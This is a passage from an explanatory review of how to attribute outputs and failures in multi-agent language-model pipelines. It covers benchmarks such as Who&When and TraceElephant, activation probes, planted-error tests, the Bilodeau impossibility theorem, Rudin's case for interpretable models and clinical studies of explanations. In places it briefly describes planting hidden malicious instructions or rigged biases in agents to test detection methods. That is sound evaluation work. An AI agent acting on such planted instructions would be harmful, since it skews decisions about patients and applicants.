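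To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the noise values are independent of each other and satisfy noise monotonicity. Noise monotonicity means that the possible outcomes have an order, and a higher noise value never moves the outcome down that order, whatever the circumstances. Under these assumptions, the answer for the loan applicant is 75%. Data from normal runs cannot refute noise monotonicity, because it is compatible with any observed frequencies. In the sepsis simulator, they tried five other randomly chosen orders and reached similar conclusions.

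Unlike refusals and approvals, the paragraphs that a language model might write have no natural order. Reusing the same random seed doesn't solve this, because a different prompt changes the probability of each next word, and one different word can alter the rest of the message. For pipelines that exchange prose, a safer report is that the missed payment raises the refusal rate from 60% to 80%. That comparison requires repeated runs but no assumption about hidden noise.

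### How often later agents absorb a change

A changed message does not always change the final output, because a later agent may correct it. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measures how often this happens. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor gives its own answer after seeing the planner's, and a critic reviews both. Barrak counts a repair when an agent replaces a wrong answer with the correct one, and harm when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

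| Model as executor | Repairs, % of questions | Harm, % of questions | Repairs, rough % of wrong answers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01 | 0.25 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 2.28 | 1.33 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27 | 0.25 | 14 |

The first two columns of percentages come from Barrak, who describes them as totals for all the experiments, but they match whole numbers of questions only for AGIEval, one of the three benchmarks, which has 263 exam questions. They are shares of all questions, including those the planner had already answered correctly. The last column is estimated from the planners' error counts, assuming that each planner made the same number of errors in all its pipelines. By this estimate, GPT-4o repaired a smaller share of the errors it received than Gemini did, although its published repair rate is higher.

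Critics also repaired some answers and harmed others. GPT-4o repaired 5.20% of answers and harmed 0.89%, while Claude repaired 3.04% and harmed 1.90%. These models are no longer current, so the exact rates matter less than how much they differ.

Agents could repair errors because they all saw the original question. In the kidney pipeline, the final agent can't correct a false "kidney impaired" message because it never sees the laboratory results. The same wrong message could therefore have a large effect in one pipeline and almost none in another, even if the agent that wrote it behaved the same way in both. Barrak's measure also works only where the correct answers are known.

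In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) changed the messages themselves in MetaGPT, the simulated software company. They divided its intermediate outputs into 12 features, such as the requirement statement, the data structures and the programming language. For each programming problem that MetaGPT had solved, a language model wrote plausible but wrong versions of these features. The researchers inserted them, let the later steps run, and looked for the smallest combinations of changes that made the final program fail.

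Each feature's score is its average over the set of problems $P$:

$$FR(f) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\;\sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}_p,\, f \in S}\frac{1}{|S|^2},$$

where $\mathcal{S}_p$ is the set of smallest failing combinations for problem $p$. A feature that causes failure alone gets 1 for that combination, and each member of a pair gets 1/4. If one applied the formula to the input factors in the kidney example, the drug would get 1 and each laboratory finding 1/4. Unlike Shapley values, these scores don't add up to the total effect, but they do give some credit to findings that matter only together.

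A wrong requirement statement was usually enough to cause failure by itself. Of the failing combinations that included it, 97.1% contained nothing else. For the programming language, the figure was 21.2%. In the rest, a wrong programming language caused failure only together with other wrong features, so a test that changed one message at a time would have missed these cases.

Lyu and colleagues could not search every combination of features. They allowed at most 100 runs per problem and combinations of up to five features, and moved on to larger combinations after ten unsuccessful attempts in a row. They also judged which later features had changed by embedding similarity, which can miss a reversal of meaning. Still, the rankings agreed well with those of two experienced programmers (correlations of 0.76 to 0.91).

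The scores also helped people repair failed runs. When people improved the three highest-scoring features, 73.6% of the programs then passed their tests, compared with 27.8% for three features chosen at random and 39.4% for the three longest. The researchers changed only what the agents had written, so the experiment did not measure which parts of the user's original request mattered.

### Choosing the effect that fits the question

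Someone contesting a decision, such as a refused loan applicant, needs the total effect, because the answer should include everything the agents would have done differently without the missed payment. The bank should therefore change the record of the missed payment in every source and run the whole pipeline repeatedly. A frozen replay could show a small effect merely because an earlier agent had already copied the missed payment into a summary.

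To repair an agent, a developer needs to know the effect of its message, which can be measured by editing the message and letting the later agents respond. A second test, run on that agent alone, shows which inputs led it to write the message. If the laboratory agent exaggerates, the first test shows how much harm the exaggeration does and the second shows which results trigger it. The total effect of creatinine would combine the two and might be zero if a later agent corrects the mistake. A frozen replay is useful for a narrower design question, such as whether the final agent still uses the raw record when it has the summary.

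Checking for a forbidden factor takes more care. Pearl quotes an American court ruling that the central question in employment discrimination is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". He treats this as a direct effect, with the applicant's qualifications held fixed. A frozen replay would also hold the agents' messages fixed, and those are not qualifications. If a summarising agent describes applicants of one religion as less reliable, freezing its summary would hide the discrimination.

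The tester should instead hold the applicant's other facts fixed, change the forbidden factor and rerun every agent. Suppose $x$ in the first loan example were the applicant's religion and $L$ an unfavourable phrase in the summary. A frozen replay would measure an effect of 0.2 and omit the 0.5 that passes through the summary. If the loan agent read only the summary, the frozen replay would measure no effect.

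Removing the forbidden factor from the application is not enough either, because an agent may infer it from something else, such as a donation to a church. Pearl makes the same point about hiring, where gender can still affect employers' decisions through other information about the applicant, even if they may not ask about it. The tester has to decide which of these indirect routes are legitimate. A lower income may be a valid reason to refuse a loan even if it correlates with religion, but a donation to a church is not. No attribution method can make that decision, but once someone has made it, the tester can change the religion and the donation together, keep the income the same, and run the pipeline again.

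## How to tell whether an attribution is correct

Even an auditor who has chosen the right effect can measure it badly. She can check her scores by hand in the kidney example, but in a real pipeline the correct attribution is unknown, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and an attribution can pass one and fail another. They compare the attribution with the judgement of people who read the log, introduce a known cause and check whether the method finds it, use the attribution to predict the result of a new change, or act on it and see whether the system improves.

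### Agreement with people who read the log

The best-known accuracy figures come from Who&When, a collection of logs that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025 with their definition of a decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, each for one question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with five agents.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves and marked the responsible agent and the step of the decisive error. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, discussed those until everyone agreed, and then checked each other's work. This took 84 hours in total. They did not correct the marked step and rerun the system, so each label reflects which correction the experts believed would have made the run succeed.

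Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was better at finding the step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but it was still right in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

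The results were more useful in aggregate. Every method correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that most often caused failures. That helps a developer decide where to look first, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what happened in her case.

Human labels have a more basic weakness when the question is about input factors. An expert can often judge whether an action was a mistake, but she can't see in a log which facts influenced a language model. A doctor who read the kidney case would mark the creatinine, because it is a good medical reason to stop the drug. If the pipeline had reacted to the word "urgent" in the referral letter instead, a wrong attribution could match her label when the correct one would not. The labels in A3Bench and in the eight-run test of sentence scores also record what readers found plausible.

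### What the log leaves out

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the prompts and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such logs. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that also records each agent's input, tool calls, agent configurations and the system's design. The runs come from a system that assembles its own teams, a single-agent programming system, and Magentic-One.

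The researchers had a language-model agent search these records for the mistake, and then took parts of the record away:

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The missing inputs mattered most for finding the step where the error occurred. If the final agent in the kidney pipeline recommends continuing the drug, its output alone doesn't show whether it made the mistake itself by ignoring the message "kidney impaired" or never received the message because of an error elsewhere in the pipeline.

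Chen and colleagues also let the method restart the system from a suspicious step and test a correction. This raised step accuracy by only three percentage points, to 33%. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. Before the experts discussed their answers, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

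The benchmarks also define the correct step differently. Suppose the laboratory agent invents a normal creatinine value at step 3, and a checking agent approves it at step 5. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is at step 3, the earliest point where a correction would have saved the run. TraceElephant would label step 5, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a set of 1,140 long failed runs, labels the step that introduced an error no agent later repaired, which is also step 3.

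Attribution is also harder when a run contains several mistakes. If no single correction rescues the run, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the one that reduces the failure most. This works when failure can be partial. But if the outcome is either right or wrong, and either of two mistakes is enough to make it wrong, correcting only one changes nothing. Both mistakes then score zero, like the two kidney findings under leave-one-out.

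### More than one defensible answer

Who&When's experts had to agree on one answer. Kim and colleagues dropped this requirement in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026). They hired three people with at least five years' experience in AI development, who independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one person marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%.

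These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, each of the others had only about a 48% chance of marking it too. A method that reproduced one expert's marks perfectly would therefore look mediocre when judged against another's. Some of the disagreement is about strategy. If agents could start a task with either a web search or code, an expert who expects the search will regard the first line of code as the mistake.

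In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and score a method by how closely its own ranking matches this one. They ran each language model three times and ranked the steps by how often the model chose them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on automatically assembled systems and 0.44 on Magentic-One, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Combining one run each from models made by different companies worked better than running one model three times.

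The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks greatly understated how well language models do this task. This is only partly convincing, because a ranking score gives credit for near misses and can't be compared directly with the percentage of steps identified exactly. The researchers also didn't score the same answers both ways. Experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the 56.1% may come from one expert having a lower threshold for calling something a mistake, or from two experts overlooking one. Still, a benchmark with one label per run will count some reasonable answers as wrong.

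### Reading a model's activations

Two papers from October 2026 look for the mistake in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a log. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, the researchers gave Who&When logs to seven small open models. They took the activations $x$ at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, which gives each step the score

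$$s(x) = w^{\top}x + b$$

after rescaling the activations. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training logs with known labels, and the step with the highest score is the prediction. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of logs from automatically assembled systems. Asking the same model in words got at most 14.3%.

The researchers interpret this as a gap between the information models encode internally and the answers they give. The researchers narrowed the gap by finding the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and connecting them to the parts that produce the answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised step accuracy to 30.2%.

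However, some of the probe's advantage could come from learning what kinds of steps the experts tended to mark, since it was trained on labelled logs and the prompted model wasn't. The researchers also trained a probe at every layer, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose the one they reported. If they chose it by its results on the test logs, those results would overstate how well it works.

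*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison by training on 2,540 runs collected separately from Who&When. Its method selects informative layers of Qwen3.5-27B and trains a small network to rank the steps. Another method, trained on the same failed runs but using text embeddings, found the right step about half as often on the automatically assembled systems. This suggests that the activations contain extra information, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

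The table shows how accuracy on Who&When has changed. The GPT-4o rows are averages of results with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Assembled systems: agent | Assembled systems: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 53% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
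| Probe on Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% | 48% | 61% | 29% |
| ReCast | – | 45% | – | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Current commercial models do far better than GPT-4o did, and at least as well as the methods that read activations. A probe's main advantage is that it works with a small model. But the percentages for the probe and the prompted commercial models are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs. With 28 logs, an accuracy of 36% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 21% to 54%, so the last four rows could easily change order.

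Other benchmarks are harder. On TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues found the right step in 36% of runs by the self-assembling system and 27% of runs by Magentic-One. The best method on *LongRCA Bench* reached 24.1%, compared with 13.2% for the next best.

The activations in both October papers come from a separate model that reads the finished log, so they show how that model represents the mistake, not how the agents reached their decisions. A better log-reading model agrees with the experts more often, but neither it nor the experts can identify which facts influenced the agents.

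### Planting the cause

If researchers insert a cause themselves, they know where it is without relying on anyone's judgment. Who&When Pro applies this idea to mistakes. *CatchBench* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as 12,326 runs, based on 26 existing benchmarks, into which its makers inserted errors at known steps.

Planted errors were much easier to find than natural ones. ReCast identified 91.4% of the planted errors, compared with 45.4% and 33.3% of the natural errors in the two parts of Who&When. Part of the difference comes from training, since ReCast was trained on other runs in Who&When Pro for the planted-error test. But GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the logs step by step without that training, also found 63.6% of the planted errors and only 32.0% and 19.0% of the natural ones.

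A random guess was right 26% of the time, so the runs with planted errors seem to be short. Planted errors may also stand out from the surrounding text, or resemble each other closely enough for a trained method to learn their style. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will find natural ones. A low score is more informative, because a method that misses an obvious planted error is unlikely to find a subtle one.

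These benchmarks plant a mistake by an agent, whereas input attribution has to find a fact that came from outside the pipeline. Some experiments described earlier did plant such facts or preferences. ContextCite nearly always ranked hidden malicious instructions first, and the study of biased loan decisions recovered most of the planted biases. Both tested single models. In a pipeline, the planted fact would also have to remain in another agent's summary.

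### A planted factor in the kidney pipeline

The kidney pipeline can illustrate a sound test. Suppose the tester instructs the pharmacy agent to write "risky drug" whenever the patient's appointment is on a Friday. She then chooses a patient with high creatinine, low urine output, a harmless drug and a Friday appointment, and a baseline patient with normal findings and a Tuesday appointment. She also gives the first patient a raised potassium value, which the laboratory agent includes in its message but no later agent uses.

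The pipeline recommends stopping the harmless drug because of the day of the week. No doctor would guess this, so a method can't succeed by choosing a medically plausible factor. A method that relies on similar wording will probably choose the drug's entry in the medication list. Methods that credit anything an agent mentions will wrongly credit the potassium.

The correct scores depend on the definition of an effect, so the tester has to choose one in advance:

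| Factor | Full re-run, Shapley | Stage by stage | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday appointment | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| High creatinine | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Low urine output | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Raised potassium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column is correct under its own definition. If the tester graded a stage-by-stage method against the first column, she would count correct scores as errors.

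A language model may not always follow the planted instruction, so she also has to measure how often it does. If the pharmacy agent follows the instruction in 90% of runs and the other agents never vary, the expected Shapley scores fall to 0.6 for Friday and 0.15 for each kidney finding. Without this check, she might blame the attribution method for missing an effect that was weaker than she thought.

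The test also needs control copies of the pipeline without the Friday instruction, so that she can count how often a method still attributes the recommendation to the day of the week. In other copies, the planted factor should arrive by two routes, affect the recommendation only in combination with another factor, or be dropped from a summary. Varying the wording and type of planted factor between training and test cases would prevent a method from learning to recognise planted factors.

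Passing such a test would show that a method can recover simple rules through several agents, but not that it works when an agent weighs twenty facts in a way nobody has written down. To test that, the tester has to change something in the real pipeline.

### Predicting a change that nobody has tried

An attribution should help someone predict how the pipeline will respond to a change. The tester calculates the scores, uses them to predict the result of a change that played no part in the calculation, and then makes the change to check the prediction. Such a prediction is close to what a refused applicant wants from an explanation, and checking it requires no human labels. Mayne and colleagues tested stated reasons in this way.

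For the original kidney patient, who takes the risky drug, one can turn each set of scores into a prediction by subtracting the scores of the factors that change from 1:

| Change | Actual output | Predicted from Shapley values | Predicted from leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal creatinine | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| No risky drug | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Normal creatinine, no risky drug | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both kidney findings normal | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

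Leave-one-out perfectly predicts the effect of changing one input at a time, but only because it measured those effects. Both methods predict the wrong result when the two kidney findings change together. A written rule, "the drug and at least one kidney finding", would predict every row correctly.

How much the test can show depends on which changes the tester makes. Suppose a pipeline refuses a loan because of a missed payment, and every altered application changes both the missed payment and the postcode. Someone who wrongly attributes the refusal to the postcode will still predict every result correctly. The tester has to change the two separately to expose the error. She should also compare the predictions with those of someone who hasn't seen the attribution, because many results are easy to guess.

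### When different systems get the same scores

The failures in the kidney table come from a general limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from some of the most popular methods can be useless for predicting the effect of a change, even when they are calculated exactly.

Their main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies efficiency, meaning that its scores add up to the change from the baseline output. With a linear method, each feature's score depends only on its own effect when the model adds up a separate effect for each feature. SHAP, a common form of Shapley values for machine-learning models, and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

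The theorem also requires a set of possible models flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under test near the case in question, and to be piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this requirement. The feature must have a range of possible values, and some of the baseline values must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

A score from a complete attribution method isn't enough to tell whether a slightly higher input would make a recommendation more or less likely. For example, two pipelines might read only a creatinine value, and both recommend stopping a drug with probability 0.1 for the baseline patient, at 80 µmol/L, and 0.9 for the actual patient, at 240. Any complete method must give creatinine a score of 0.8 in both. In one pipeline, the probability rises steadily with creatinine, so a slightly higher value would make the recommendation more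 likely. In the other, the probability peaks at 200 and then falls because the final agent starts to recommend urgent referral instead, so a slightly higher value would make the recommendation less likely.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such pairs for any score and any two local behaviours. They state the result in terms of a yes-or-no test based only on the scores, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting the behaviour among models that have it, and its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct all-clear among models that don't. For every such test,

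$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would do equally well, with 0.5 for both.

This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores usually mislead. The researchers therefore trained ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes in the feature affected the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at small changes around a case, such as gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

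Leave-one-out is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover the kidney pipeline, where each finding is either present or absent. A similar problem occurs there, though, because a pipeline that added up the three factors' scores would have the same Shapley values.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions. Even one group of correlated features can make scores for individual features fail, but scoring correlated features, such as the two kidney findings, as a group can avoid this problem.

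Bilodeau and colleagues recommend naming the task before choosing the method. For example, a user who wants to know whether a small change in a feature matters can try many small changes and check the model's output. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, they can guarantee how often this will work. In their example, a 5% change in a feature matters if it shifts the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives a detection rate above 90% after five evaluations for one feature, but reaching that rate takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for ten features that may change together.

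Whether an attribution is correct depends on the task. An attribution can correctly divide up the difference from a baseline patient but wrongly predict the effect of a slightly higher creatinine. In a language-model pipeline, even one different word in a prompt can reverse the recommendation. If the task is to answer one question about how a change would affect one applicant's recommendation, rerunning the pipeline with that change may take less computation than calculating scores for every factor.

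### Using an attribution to improve the system

Developers often use attribution to decide what to fix. They can test an attribution by checking whether fixing the highest-scoring agent improves the results more than fixing another agent. Mao, Lu and colleagues ran this test in October 2026 on six systems for programming, question answering and mathematics (*IF-MAP*).

IF-MAP rewrites one agent's prompt in up to ten ways, runs the whole system each time and measures the change in its error rate. An embedding model represents each rewrite as a shift $v$ away from the original prompt. Dividing by the length of the shift gives a direction $u = v/\lVert v\rVert$ and a change in error per unit of rewriting, $y$. The method then fits a vector $g$ such that

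$$y \approx g^{\top}u,$$

and the length of $g$ is the agent's score. A high score means that the system's results respond strongly to changes in that agent's prompt.

The researchers then improved each agent in turn and compared the actual gains with the ranking. Kendall's correlation is the share of agent pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties.

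| How the agent was chosen | Correlation with actual gains | Average gain from a better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| IF-MAP | 0.74 | 3.8 points |
| FAMAS, a failure-attribution method | 0.71 | 3.3 points |
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.27 | 2.7 points |
| At random | – | 1.9 points |

The ranking also predicted the gains from giving an agent a stronger language model, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.80. This is good evidence for the ranking because the method had changed only prompts.

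The agent that causes the most failures may not be the one most worth improving. Suppose the laboratory agent causes 60 of a pipeline's 100 failures because many of the reports it receives are illegible scans. A better prompt for that agent might prevent five of those failures. The final agent causes only ten, but a new instruction to request a repeat test when a laboratory message looks uncertain could prevent 30 of the 100. A perfect failure attribution would name the laboratory agent, but the developer would prevent more failures by changing the final agent. *Agents That Matter* found a similar difference between the agents a system needs and the agents worth improving.

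The log reader's low correlation therefore does not prove that it identified the wrong agents. Nor does it show that failure attribution is useless for planning improvements, because FAMAS did nearly as well as Mao and colleagues' own method and outperformed it on one of the programming systems. On three of the six systems, the log reader's choice also led to the same average gain as IF-MAP's. Many of the published correlations are what one would expect from systems with only three agents, where swapping two adjacent agents in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 1/3.

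IF-MAP can also indicate that an agent's prompt has room for improvement when the results are only sensitive to changes in it. If the prompt is already as good as it can be, every rewrite may make the results worse. The fitted straight line would then wrongly predict that changing the prompt in the opposite direction would improve them.

A gain in performance is an average over many tasks, so it can't confirm why one applicant was refused. Measuring a gain also requires a way to recognise better results, which is easier for a programming problem than for a loan decision. A correct attribution may also reveal nothing to improve, as when it identifies a patient's high creatinine and the reading is accurate.

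A comparable test for input factors could use recommendations that turned out to be wrong because of faulty records. Reviewers would check only three facts per case, either the three highest-scoring facts or three chosen at random. If the scores helped them find more of the faulty records, the attribution would be useful for deciding what to verify. It would take a separate test with clinicians to find out whether the attribution also helps doctors make better decisions at the bedside.

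## Explaining afterwards or designing for explanation in medicine, credit and audit

An auditor has to test an attribution because the pipeline doesn't show how it produced a recommendation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that nobody should use such a system for a high-stakes decision if a transparent one would perform as well. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is the best-known case against post-hoc attribution.

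### Rudin's argument

An explanation that matched a black-box model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases. If it matches the model for 90% of credit applicants, the other 10% get a false explanation and can't tell that it is false.

In the kidney example, the rule "the drug, and either kidney finding" reproduces every recommendation, so a hospital could use it instead of the three agents.

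Rudin also disputes that opaque models are more accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful fields. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 100 items, yet a short list of rules using only age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. Short rules also make it easier to notice a typing error in someone's record. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues explain why simple models may often match complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, many models fit the data almost equally well, and some are likely to be simple.

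### A pipeline that shows its reasons

Rudin wrote about single models, but her argument implies a design for pipelines too. Agents would exchange typed messages (records with fixed fields) instead of paragraphs. A laboratory message would contain the creatinine value, its unit, the time of measurement and a link to the original record. "Not measured" and "normal" would be separate entries. An interpretable predictor, such as a points table, would make the recommendation. A language model would only put the result into words, and a log would link each sentence the model wrote to a factor in the predictor.

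Suppose a loan pipeline adds up points and approves applicants who reach 65. One applicant scores 40, with 20 points for payment history, 15 for existing debt and 5 for length of residence. The points table shows exactly how much each factor added to the total. If the language model writes "You missed two credit card payments in spring", the log links the sentence to the payment-history field, its 20 points and a line in the credit report. Software can delete any sentence without such a link.

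A typed message can still be wrong. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used the language model Llama 3 to turn hospital notes into fixed categories. It was 95% accurate for alcohol and tobacco use but only 63% accurate for home environment. A field containing "homeless" looks as exact as a laboratory value, so the log should also keep the words in the note that led the model to choose it.

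### What a transparent design gives up

Interpretable models can be less accurate. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) put the possible loss at 5% to 10% of discrimination, a model's ability to rank patients by risk. But they also cite several studies in which a simple regression model approached or matched complex ones.

Language models can also extract useful information from text. Ahmed and colleagues predicted which psychiatric patients would return to the emergency department within 30 days. Adding categories that Llama 3 extracted raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.76. The AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The gain was small, and a transparent predictor could use the same categories.

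A more serious drawback is that fixed fields can't hold facts nobody planned for. Suppose the applicant encloses a letter showing that the bank caused her missed payments. A language model that reads the whole application might take this into account, but a points table with no field for it would lead the bank to refuse her wrongly, even though everyone could see how the table produced that decision.

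Doctors also use tools that do not explain their outputs. Wang and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which doctors trust because of evidence that they work. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make a similar argument in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations of individual decisions, but the alternative they recommend is to validate the model thoroughly.

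Validation can show that a hospital's system is accurate overall, but in many countries an applicant refused credit is still entitled to reasons. Banks and hospitals that already use opaque pipelines also need a way to audit them before they can replace them.

### SHAP results turned into sentences

Several medical systems from 2026 follow part of the transparent design. A conventional model predicts a risk, SHAP scores the factors, and a language model writes the explanation. These pipelines have only two agents, and they use a complex predictor where Rudin would use an interpretable one.

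*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) presents MedROAD V3, which combines three models to predict whether a patient in cardiac intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours. If the predicted risk is high enough, the software sends Claude the five largest SHAP values from one of the three, an XGBoost model, and Claude writes a three-sentence alert. The SHAP values therefore explain only part of the system that produced the prediction.

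Boulanger examined 180 cases above the alert threshold. In 42% of them, the factor with the largest SHAP value was administrative, usually the time since admission. In another 23%, it was a flag for a missing measurement, often lactate. The software still listed these factors under the heading "Top physiological drivers". It also described every change in a laboratory value as "rising", so Claude received a falling troponin (a marker of heart damage) as a rising one.

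An automatic check compared the numbers in each alert with those Claude had received. It could not catch the troponin error, because the alert used the wrong word with correct numbers. This check and a second one on the text rejected seven alerts, all wrongly. A filter for demographic descriptions rejected four of them because of the word "white" in "white blood cell count".

The SHAP results did expose a problem with the model. Doctors often order a lactate test because they are already worried, so a model that uses the existence of the test may partly predict what the staff have noticed. When Boulanger retrained the model using only the 29 features that record how staff documented and managed the patient, it reached an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.815 for all features. Removing those 29 features lowered the AUROC by only 0.007, and Boulanger recommends removing them before a prospective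 trial.

This is a good argument for keeping post-hoc attribution as a tool for developers. The scores led to a simpler, more defensible model, but they would have misled a doctor who read them as facts about the patient's body.

In a third system, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, had GPT-4o write reports on intensive care patients. Adding the predicted risk of death and the SHAP values raised the reports' average quality score by 1.2 to 5.3 points out of 100, depending on the prompt. The prompt itself mattered more. Without the added information, reports averaged 68.4 with the simplest prompt and 88.6 with the most elaborate. GPT-4o also recommended tests and treatments in these reports, but the SHAP values explain only the risk estimate, not why GPT-4o recommended a particular treatment.

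The three evaluations covered different parts of the systems:

| System | Prediction | Wording | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanger | AUROC 0.816 on 5,049 patients kept out of training | Automatic checks of 180 alerts; no clinical evaluation | Retraining without suspect features |
| Ahmed and colleagues | AUC 0.76 | A medical student and a graduate student found 99 of 100 explanations correct | Not tested |
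| Yeh and colleagues | AUROC 0.829 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1,080 reports, after agreeing closely with six clinicians on 90 others | Not tested |

The result of 99 out of 100 is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The two evaluators compared the explanations with patient records and SHAP rankings, so an explanation that accurately repeated a misleading SHAP ranking would still have passed. The kidney-injury study described earlier gives another reason for caution, because its language model repeated the SHAP features it received but barely changed its predictions.

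### Whether explanations help clinicians notice errors

An accurate explanation is useful in clinical care only if it helps clinicians decide when to reject a recommendation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions shown to them came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

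| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (the table's figures are rounded), which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit. Heat maps are also hard to interpret, and a sentence such as "the model predicted pneumonia because the patient is 82" might have exposed the bias more clearly.

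*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) later compared two styles of explanation. In the experiment, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI. Some saw the relevant area marked on the X-ray, while others saw similar images from past cases. Marking the area improved accuracy when the advice was correct. But physicians also trusted this kind of explanation more readily whether or not the advice was correct, which is dangerous when the advice is wrong.

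Written advice can mislead clinicians too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians trained to use AI. One group received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases and scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than the group that received error-free advice. No group saw the same advice without its reasoning, so the trial can't show whether the reasoning made the errors more or less persuasive.

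None of these experiments followed real patients. Wang and colleagues' review of research up to March 2026 found no prospective trial in anaesthesia and surgery that compared AI with explanations to the same AI without them. A hospital therefore shouldn't count on explanations to protect patients from a faulty pipeline. It should test its own staff with recommendations it knows to be wrong.

### What an American lender has to disclose

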